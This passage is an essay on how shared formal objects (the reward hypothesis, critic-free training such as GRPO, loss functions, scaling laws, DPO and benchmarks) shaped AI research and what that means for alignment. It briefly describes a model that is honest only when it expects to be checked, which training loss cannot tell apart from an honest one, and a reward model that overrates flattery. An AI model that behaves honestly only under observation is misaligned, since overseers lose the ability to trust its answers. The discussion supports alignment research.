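In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The preferences must cover every pair of options, must not form cycles, and must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one. When one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it. The fifth axiom says that putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount specific to that step, but may not change the preference in any other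 way.

The person in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example can't rank political freedom against material security, which violates the requirement that preferences cover every pair of options. Safety limits can violate another requirement. Suppose a factory's managers want as much output as possible, provided that its average safety margin doesn't fall below zero.

| Plan | Average output | Average safety margin |
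|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| A on half the days, C on the rest | 1 | 1 |
| B on half the days, C on the rest | 2 | 0.5 |

The factory prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When it mixes each with C, both mixtures respect the limit and the one with B produces more, so the preference reverses. No single reward can represent this reversal. This matters for alignment because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's requirements for a model are also limits on averages, and a developer who replaces such a limit with a penalty in the reward has changed the goal.

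Risk aversion can conflict with the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on the past, but a Markov reward does not. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem in this example.

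A shared object can also direct a field's attention. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit the reward hypothesis with many of the field's most celebrated results, and think reinforcement learning could become the paradigm for a science of intelligent agents. But they think three habits stand in the way. Researchers study environments more than agents, treat learning as a search that ends when it finds a solution, and assume that reward can express any goal. They have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, for which dynamic programming can find an optimal policy, but no standard model of an agent. The paper recommends dropping the first two habits and being more careful with the third.

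The mathematics may have caused the neglect, which is hard to prove but plausible, because people tend to work on problems where they can prove theorems. This possibility is a particular concern for alignment researchers, who often need to know what is going on inside an agent.

### Training language models without a critic

Much of today's reinforcement learning is used to train language models, and many developers no longer use a learned value function for this. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network called a critic alongside the main model. The critic estimates the value after each token (a word or piece of a word), and training makes a token more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate.

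*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that researchers hadn't established good practice for turning a language model into a value function.

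The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. Each answer's advantage, the number that training uses to reinforce or discourage it, is

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58. With 64 answers per question, the method raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek also used the method for a much larger model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

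The group average still estimates a value, the reward the model can expect from that question. In the corridor, GRPO would estimate the value of room A by sending several agents through and averaging their rewards, but it would not estimate values for B or C. This is a good tradeoff when a task is one short answer but a poor one when a task takes hours, because each extra attempt uses a lot of compute and a single number has to cover thousands of decisions. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If it succeeds 5% of the time, that happens in 44% of groups of 16.

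### How common critic-free training is in 2026

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and that interest in critics has since revived. No one seems to have counted how many developers use critics, and the large closed laboratories publish little about their methods. But *ClawGym II* (2026) treats PPO and GRPO as the two mainstream approaches for training agents, so GRPO is common but not universal.

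Several teams that train models for long tasks have gone back to critics. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai switched from GRPO, which it used for earlier GLM models, to PPO for GLM-5.2 because the tasks were so long that it had split attempts into pieces and couldn't easily average them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty with split sessions, and adds that a critic lets developers penalise one bad step, such as a faulty tool call, without penalising the whole attempt. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer's command line. Its developers tried GRPO first, but the agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks both times they measured it, and they chose PPO with a full-size critic. Others look for a compromise. *SAPO* (2026) puts the policy and the value function in one model, and *AgentOPSD* (2026) restores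 a value signal for each turn of a conversation without training a value network.

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when a critic is worth having. They measure how closely a training step points in the ideal direction, the one that increases expected reward fastest. With B attempts per step, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

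c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν is the noise in the method's estimates and c is the best it could do with unlimited attempts. A critic usually reduces ν, but its mistakes can also lower c, and more attempts don't correct that. As an illustration, let a method with a critic have c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without have c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At 100 attempts per step the critic wins by 0.57 to 0.30, and at 10,000 it loses by 0.80 to 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500.

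The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342). At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less compute. The critic helped more on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO needed a batch of only 4 to overtake the PPO variant that relied most on its critic when episodes lasted 5 actions, but a batch of 65,536 when they lasted 200. *Learning Without Critics?* also found that critics remained essential for long tasks in classical control problems. The command-line results come from one starting model and one training run per setting, so the exact crossover points may not carry over to other models.

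So developers kept the theory built around the field's central object, the value function, even after they stopped training a network to estimate values in the field's most prominent application. They still define success as expected reward and still estimate a value from each group. Wei and colleagues could compare the two methods fairly because both estimate the same mathematical quantity. A formal object for alignment might likewise help researchers reason even if no laboratory's training code ever computed it.

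The episode also shows that a shared theory can settle little in practice. Researchers had understood the trade-off between noise and bias for decades, yet developers moved away from critics and partly back within about two years, mainly because of memory, reliability and task length.

Both methods take the reward as given. In Go the rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo's developers never had to ask whether winning was the right goal. But if a reward model scores flattery too highly, even a perfect value function will predict the inflated score.

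## What loss functions did for deep learning

A reward model learns by minimising a loss, and so does nearly every other network in deep learning. The general recipe is empirical risk minimisation. A researcher collects n examples, picks a loss ℓ(h, x) that measures how badly a model h does on an example x, and looks for the model with the lowest average

(ℓ(h, x₁) + ℓ(h, x₂) + … + ℓ(h, xₙ)) / n.

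This average is the empirical risk. It is a proxy for what the researcher actually wants, which is a low average on new examples from the same source. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this recipe describes pre-training on text, fine-tuning on labelled answers, and reinforcement learning, where the loss is the negative of the reward. Their Aligned-PAC framework extends the recipe to many requirements at once.

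Researchers used loss minimisation before they described it formally. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the Perceptron, a machine that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes and adjusted its coefficients whenever it got one wrong. Hardt and Recht note in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that researchers now recognise this rule as a standard way of minimising a suitable loss. They also think that many later advances came from turning new problems into model fitting, so loss became universal partly because researchers reshaped their problems to suit it.

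### A price for every improvement

For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/20 for three tokens in a row. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to this power gives the perplexity, about 7.4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

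Small differences in loss add up over a text. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, lowering the loss by ΔL per word makes a text of n words e^(nΔL) times as probable. A reduction of 0.01 makes a 1,000-word text about 22,000 times as probable.

Because everyone reports the loss, researchers can measure how much computation an improvement saves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) defines a "compute multiplier" for optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. The multiplier compares the computation a new optimiser used with the computation an older one would need to reach the same loss. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026), the standard optimiser, AdamW, needed 1.55 times as much computation as the optimiser Muon to reach a loss of 2.635, and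 2.01 times as much as a modified version of Muon.

Measuring progress by the cost of reaching a given loss lets people combine work they did separately. If an architecture team halves the number of operations needed to reach that loss, and a hardware team halves the cost of an operation, reaching it costs a quarter as much, and neither team has to understand what the other did. Two changes to the training method may overlap, so gains of 1.5 and 1.2 times may not multiply to 1.8, but anyone can measure the combined gain by training a model with both.

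The better choice of optimiser depends on whether data or training time is scarce. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models and found that Muon always reached a lower loss from the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because the Muon calculation took up more than half the time.

Loss is harder to use for comparing training data, because a team that trains on simpler text can get a lower loss on that text without having a better model. People who work on data therefore need a fixed test text, and their results depend heavily on which text they choose. Differences in data also limit the evidence that loss tracks ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities even when their architectures differ, provided that they learned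 from the same data.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the computation grows. The curve is shallow. Doubling the number of parameters (the network's weights) cut the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would have taken roughly 10,000 times as many. But the curve was regular enough for developers to plan with. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used formula in 2022:

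L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of many training runs.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so developers can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. At the best split, shifting a little computation either way does not lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a developer with a budget of 1.2 × 10²² operations should train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and quadrupling the budget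 doubles both numbers.

Two leading groups reached contradictory conclusions, and others could work out why because both groups had measured the same thing. Lourie and colleagues report that a later study traced the discrepancy to factors such as which parameters the groups counted and how carefully they tuned each size of model. Alignment researchers who disagree about whether interpretability is promising have no comparable way to find the source of their disagreement.

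In 2026 researchers still use the formula, mostly with amendments. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the last two terms to a further power, which changes the predicted loss but not the rule for dividing the budget. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) drops the assumption that fresh text never runs out. The formula is also used outside language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits it to a model of biological cells, with α = 0.81 and β = 0.57. With these values, ten times the computation should be used to train a model 2.6 times as large on 3.9 times as much data.

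*Puro-2B* (2026), a report from a small laboratory, shows how developers use the law and when they ignore it. Its test models were all trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and using a variant of Muon improved them as much as 1.19 times the computation would have. The report estimates that the variant would save 16% of the computation on a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 700 tokens per parameter, or 35 times the supposed optimum. Developers often train small models for this long because small models are cheaper to run afterwards, and the formula leaves out the cost of running them.

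Lourie and colleagues tried to fit scaling laws to models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. They then used small models to study where a Transformer should have its normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field years to settle. But they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

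### One equation for 23 methods

Cross-entropy is only one of many losses. Researchers who want a network to learn useful representations of images, for example, have invented dozens. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, proved that more than 23 existing methods minimise a single expression, the average over all data points i of

KL(p, q) = the sum over j of p(j|i) × ln(p(j|i) / q(j|i)).

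Here p(j|i) is the probability of picking j as a neighbour of i according to the training signal, and q(j|i) is the same probability according to what the model has learned. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they match. If p puts all its weight on one correct label, the divergence reduces to −ln q(label), which is cross-entropy. Other choices of p and q give other methods.

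| Method | Neighbours in the training signal (p) | Neighbours in what the model learns (q) |
|---|---|---|
| SNE, which draws complex data as a map | Points close together in the original data | Points close together on the map |
| SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images | Altered copies of the same image | Images with similar features |
| k-means, which sorts data into clusters | Points close together in the original data | Points in the same cluster |
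| The new method | Altered copies of an image, and images similar to it | Images in the same cluster |

Alshammari and colleagues arranged the known methods in a grid, with a column for each p and a row for each q. Some cells were empty, and they built a new method to fill the one where SimCLR's column met the k-means row. They also adapted a technique from methods related to SimCLR, which allows for the chance that two images treated as unrelated belong together. In the new framework, this only required mixing a little uniform probability into p.

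They tested the method on ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, without giving it the labels. They scored the result by matching clusters to categories in the most favourable way and counting the images that ended up in the right one. With features from a medium-sized network, the method scored 64.8%, against 58.6% for TEMI, the previous best. With a small network, the lead was only one point. The paper's headline gain of 8% seems to refer to the largest network, for which its results table has no TEMI score.

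So unification did produce a new result here. On the medium network, a plain version without the borrowed techniques already scored 63.0%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from filling the cell. On the small network, the plain version was worse than TEMI and needed the borrowed techniques to beat it. This is one success, by the people who drew the grid, and someone might have tried the same combination without the grid. The equation also came late, since the oldest method in the grid dates from 1901. Others have already begun to question the equation's form, and *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores replacements for the KL divergence.

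### A reward function inside every language model

Alignment research has a unification of its own. Developers who use RLHF first fit a reward model r, then train the language model to maximise

the average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two steps can be one.

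Start with the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the quantity that RLHF maximises becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*, so π* is the policy that RLHF is looking for. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

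r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The formula for fitting reward models uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π*(B) / π_ref(B))].

Any language model, together with the model it started from, implies a reward function. Suppose training raises the probability of answer A from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of answer B from 0.4 to 0.2, with the scaling parameter β set to 0.5. The implied reward of A is then 0.69 higher than that of B, which predicts that a judge will prefer A two times out of three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the judges' verdicts, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

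In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, but DPO's main advantage was simplicity. The identity is exact only for the best possible policy, which real training does not reach. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with DPO-style implicit ones trained from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones depended more on exact wording and ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

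### What the general families added

DPO soon had many variants, which theorists soon grouped into families. One family, ΨPO, includes both RLHF and DPO and led to a variant called IPO, according to *SLIME* (2026). In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) noticed that predicting which of two answers a judge will prefer is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians had been developing losses for decades. Each of these losses can be used to train a language model by applying it to z, the implied lead of the preferred answer.

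| Loss from statistics | Formula | Existing preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^−z) | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO |
| Exponential | e^−z | None |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | None |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | None |

Comparing the losses in this family explains a known weakness of DPO. The hinge and squared losses are zero at z = 1, so minimizing them does not widen the lead any further. The logistic loss is still 0.31 there and keeps falling as z grows, so if judges always prefer A to B, DPO can keep widening A's lead indefinitely.

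This table had gaps too, but filling them didn't help much. Tang and colleagues found that all six losses performed about equally well once they tuned β for each. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems using DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than DPO. The best scored four points higher, which could be a real gain that five runs and a strict statistical test were too weak to confirm. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, but it came first in a separate comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point and the size of the model changes it by about 50.

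The two tables probably differ because their cells vary different things. In I-Con's grid, moving to another column changes what the model learns from. Models trained with Tang's losses all learn from the same verdicts, and the losses differ only in how steeply they penalise a mistake. Knowing that the choice of loss matters little is useful because it frees people to work on something else, such as the verdicts.

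### Equal loss, different behaviour

Loss is an average over the available data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much this average can leave out. They trained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The data consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, and the data included no maps.

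Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The models' final pre-training losses all fell within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Models with a lower loss tended to do better, but loss explained only 17% of the variation in scores. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random draw would give. On unseen questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed on the mixed questions did as well as those that passed.

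The cause was how each model represented the cities. When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into a model's activations throughout training, its score on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates made no difference. They also tried to transfer one good model's ability to two poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs left their scores at about 7%, even though they agreed with it on 81% of next tokens before this training and slightly more afterward. Training them to match its activations raised their scores to 27% and 28%.

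These are tiny models in an artificial world, and only the experiment on copying activations has a counterpart in real language models, two small ones from the Pythia family. The result also doesn't contradict the finding that equal perplexity means equal capability, because that finding concerns ordinary benchmarks, while Yang and Park tested models after further training, on kinds of input that this training left out. *Nexus* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences: of two models with the same average loss, the one closer to the best solution for each separate part of the data should generalise better.

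Many of alignment's problems have this form. An honest model and one that is honest only when it expects someone to check can give the same answers throughout training, and so have the same loss. The self-driving example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua was easier in one respect, because the hazards were rare but present in the data, so developers could give them more weight. Mixed questions were absent from Yang and Park's fine-tuning data, so no reweighting of those examples would have separated the good models from the bad. Developers have the same problem with situations they can't safely create.

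Yang and Park found a better predictor of generalisation than loss by applying a linear probe, a simple test of what can be read off a model's activations, before any fine-tuning. The top tenth of models by this test included 7 of the 15 that would generalise best. That is far from reliable, but the probe revealed something about the networks that their loss did not. Yang and Park had the advantage of knowing the true map of their models' world, whereas nobody has a comparable reference for honesty to check a chatbot's activations against.

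## What benchmarks did for AI research

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods without agreeing on why any of them works. AI researchers came to rely on benchmarks after thirty years in which their leading figures couldn't agree on what they were trying to build. Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 researchers, funders and executives, read archives such as those of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, and tracked the popularity of different methods across 90,000 papers. They divide the history into a period of rival schools (until 1987), one in which many methods competed on benchmarks (1987 to 2011), and one in which deep learning took over (2012 to 2021).

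### Rival schools without a common test

At Carnegie Mellon, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that think as people do. John McCarthy, at Stanford, relied on formal logic. Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, while Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the Perceptron, modeled his work on the brain. They disagreed about whether a good theory should resemble the brain or the mind, be simple, or be mathematically rigorous, so one school's success didn't count against the others. McCarthy complained that the schools tended to have "separate empires". Soares says much the same of alignment researchers whose efforts don't combine.

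The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave the leading groups two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. In the 1980s its managers often lacked the expertise to evaluate the work, and at progress meetings they judged it partly by how nervous the speaker looked. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks, and the methods rarely worked on larger problems. When commercial AI systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, much of the funding disappeared.

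Koch and Peterson also blame weak computers and a poor understanding of the mind and brain. A common test in 1965 might only have shown that nothing worked yet.

### The common task framework

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the field got little money for most of the next 17 years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed funding it through competitions, and his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first in 1987.

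Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework. As Donoho explains in *50 Years of Data Science*, all the competitors get the same public training data, which includes the right answers, and use it to build a rule that predicts those answers. A referee runs each rule on a test set that the competitors can't see and reports a score. In speech recognition, the score was the share of words that a system transcribed correctly. DARPA gave the winner a grant but required everyone to share their methods.

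The datasets were small by today's standards. For TIMIT, one of the oldest speech benchmarks, 630 people each read ten sentences aloud, about five hours of speech in total, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*.

Wayne's first competition had two entries. Carnegie Mellon sent a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN sent a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to find the words most likely to have produced a sound. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but theoretically minded linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly. The next year, when five more teams took part, it beat the rule-based system decisively. Counting correct words is a crude measure, since it ignores meaning and weights every word equally, but it settled the dispute between the two approaches in two years, which argument had failed to do.

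The scores also let funders see progress. Small gains were routine, but a large jump suggested a new idea that others should copy. Newcomers could join by downloading a dataset and trying to beat the best result, without choosing a school of thought. An abstract for a talk at the AAAS (2011) meeting says the competitions were meant to guard against fraud but turned out to help researchers communicate. It suggests that their most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results. The speech researcher Kenneth Church recalls in *Datasets* that people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

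The practice spread through the study of language. Church and Hestness (2019) report in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. They add that everyone prefers evaluation to debates won by the highest-paid person.

This history is the best support for Marks's proposal, because DARPA's competitions eased all four problems he sees in alignment: slow growth, no way to compare lines of research, too much influence for a few people, and late feedback. But someone other than the researchers then had to choose the tasks. Koch and Peterson stress that AI researchers gave up much of their independence, first to DARPA and later to the technology companies that made many of the most widely used benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that researchers often adopt a popular benchmark without questioning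 its assumptions, so the field also chooses values when it chooses tasks.

### How one method took over

For 25 years, AI research stayed varied despite its benchmarks. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all scored reasonably well, and each was fashionable for some years. Journals also asked for more than accuracy. Many papers plotted a "learning curve" of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that needed little data. Theoretical work also did well, including PAC learning, which linked accuracy to the amount of data and computation a method needed.

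Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by more than ten percentage points in a competition to classify ImageNet's photographs. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's. The main advance was the ability to train it on graphics cards, which let its developers use 60 million parameters where the older network had about 10,000. Other methods couldn't exploit the new hardware and data to the same extent.

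To measure what followed, Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches, and estimated how fast researchers published on each. Work on neural networks took off in 2013, while work on the others stayed roughly level. So the decline they describe is in the other approaches' share of papers. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 4,000 and the older methods stay at 500, their share drops from 50% to 12.5% without anyone abandoning them. The counts also miss people who used these methods outside the leading AI conferences, as many scientists still do.

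Koch and Peterson think benchmarks contributed because the safest way to publish a record score is to adjust the current best system. They also blame the cost of large models, which gave a few companies the power to set the agenda. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, calls the relationship between benchmarks and large networks a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were very good at, and the networks were so opaque that it was hard to judge them any other way. This seems right, and the 25 years of variety suggest that benchmarks alone wouldn't have been enough.

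As AI research came to rely on benchmarks, tables of accuracy largely replaced learning curves, and developers no longer had to explain how their systems worked. Alignment researchers now have to deal with the resulting lack of understanding, which interpretability researchers are trying to remedy.

### Why the rankings held up

Statisticians would have predicted that all this would fail. Suppose researchers choose k models in advance and test each on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is then within

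√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million. But the guarantee fails if people look at the scores before deciding what to try next. Imagine someone who answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, repeats this 1,000 times, keeps the attempts that happened to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The result will score about 57% on that test and 50% on any new one.

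The standard advice was therefore to restrict access to the test set. Machine learning researchers instead published their test sets online and competed on them for years. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things like frogs and trucks.

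Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They built a new ImageNet test set with photos from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. Then they tested models from a decade of research on it.

| Model | Accuracy on the old images | Accuracy on the new images | Old rank | New rank |
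|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 points but stayed in almost the same order. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Overfitting to the old images should have made the newest models lose the most, since their developers had the longest record of earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched the originals.

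Hardt's department built "ImageNot", a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible except in its size and number of classes. The department selected the images from a noisy web crawl by their captions alone. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that well-known architectures retrained on this data ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The department also proved that when labellers are unreliable, collecting one label each for many examples ranks models better than collecting several labels each for fewer examples.

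Hardt concludes that the way a benchmark ranks models carries over to other settings, but the scores don't. He thinks it was mostly luck that reusing test sets did no serious harm, though he doesn't claim to explain this fully.

### Benchmarks that last about a year

ImageNet remained useful for nearly a decade, but FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lasted 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), a test of reasoning across many disciplines, was 8% when it was published. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic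 (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

Once all the leading models score near 100%, a benchmark can't rank them. Hardt describes other reasons why rankings are less reliable for language models than they were for image classifiers. Developers train on much of the internet, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing. And when models become as good as the people or models that grade them, researchers struggle to find a trustworthy judge. At that point, even the best statistical correction for a biased AI judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

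When a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others whose performance hasn't changed. Suppose a leaderboard counts how many rivals each model beats on each of five tasks. Model A beats model B on three and loses on two, so A leads by 3 to 2. Then a weak model C enters. It loses to both on the three tasks A won, but on the other two it beats A and loses to B. Now B leads A by 7 to 6.

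Companies have reasons to overlook such problems. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers choose to highlight work more as flexible marketing stories than as standard measurements. It also argues that many of these benchmarks are described as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a different complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark is harming mathematics. Tao had raised the question of the field's goals and values in a talk that July, according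 to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

Their objection would hold even if every score were accurate. When people had to solve these problems themselves, solving them usually brought understanding, so a solution was a good proxy for understanding. AI has weakened that link. Automated researchers already improve safety scores in alignment, and something similar could happen there if nobody works out why their methods succeed.

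### Safety scores that follow general ability

Scores on an alignment benchmark can rise for reasons that have little to do with alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks just measure how capable a model is. They compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exams. They scored each model's capability using the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.

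They then ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. With five models, swapping the top two and the bottom two gives 0.8.

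Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, correlated with capability at 0.787. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two anonymous models, correlated at 0.621. The correlations with training computation were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615. A developer could therefore raise either score by training a bigger model and call the result progress on alignment, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by safetywashing.

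They compare these figures with an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of ability tests. This makes the result look a little worse than it is, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. If the combined score accounts for 71% of the variation, an ability test will typically correlate with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. By that standard, MT-Bench is much like another ability test, and Chatbot Arena somewhat less so. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and correlations tend to be higher in such a mixed group than among models of similar ability.

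When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research achieved anything. The benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may cause fewer accidents. Both of these benchmarks also measure what users like, which naturally includes competence. Ren and colleagues found that researchers could rarely guess beforehand which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and they recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report the correlation.

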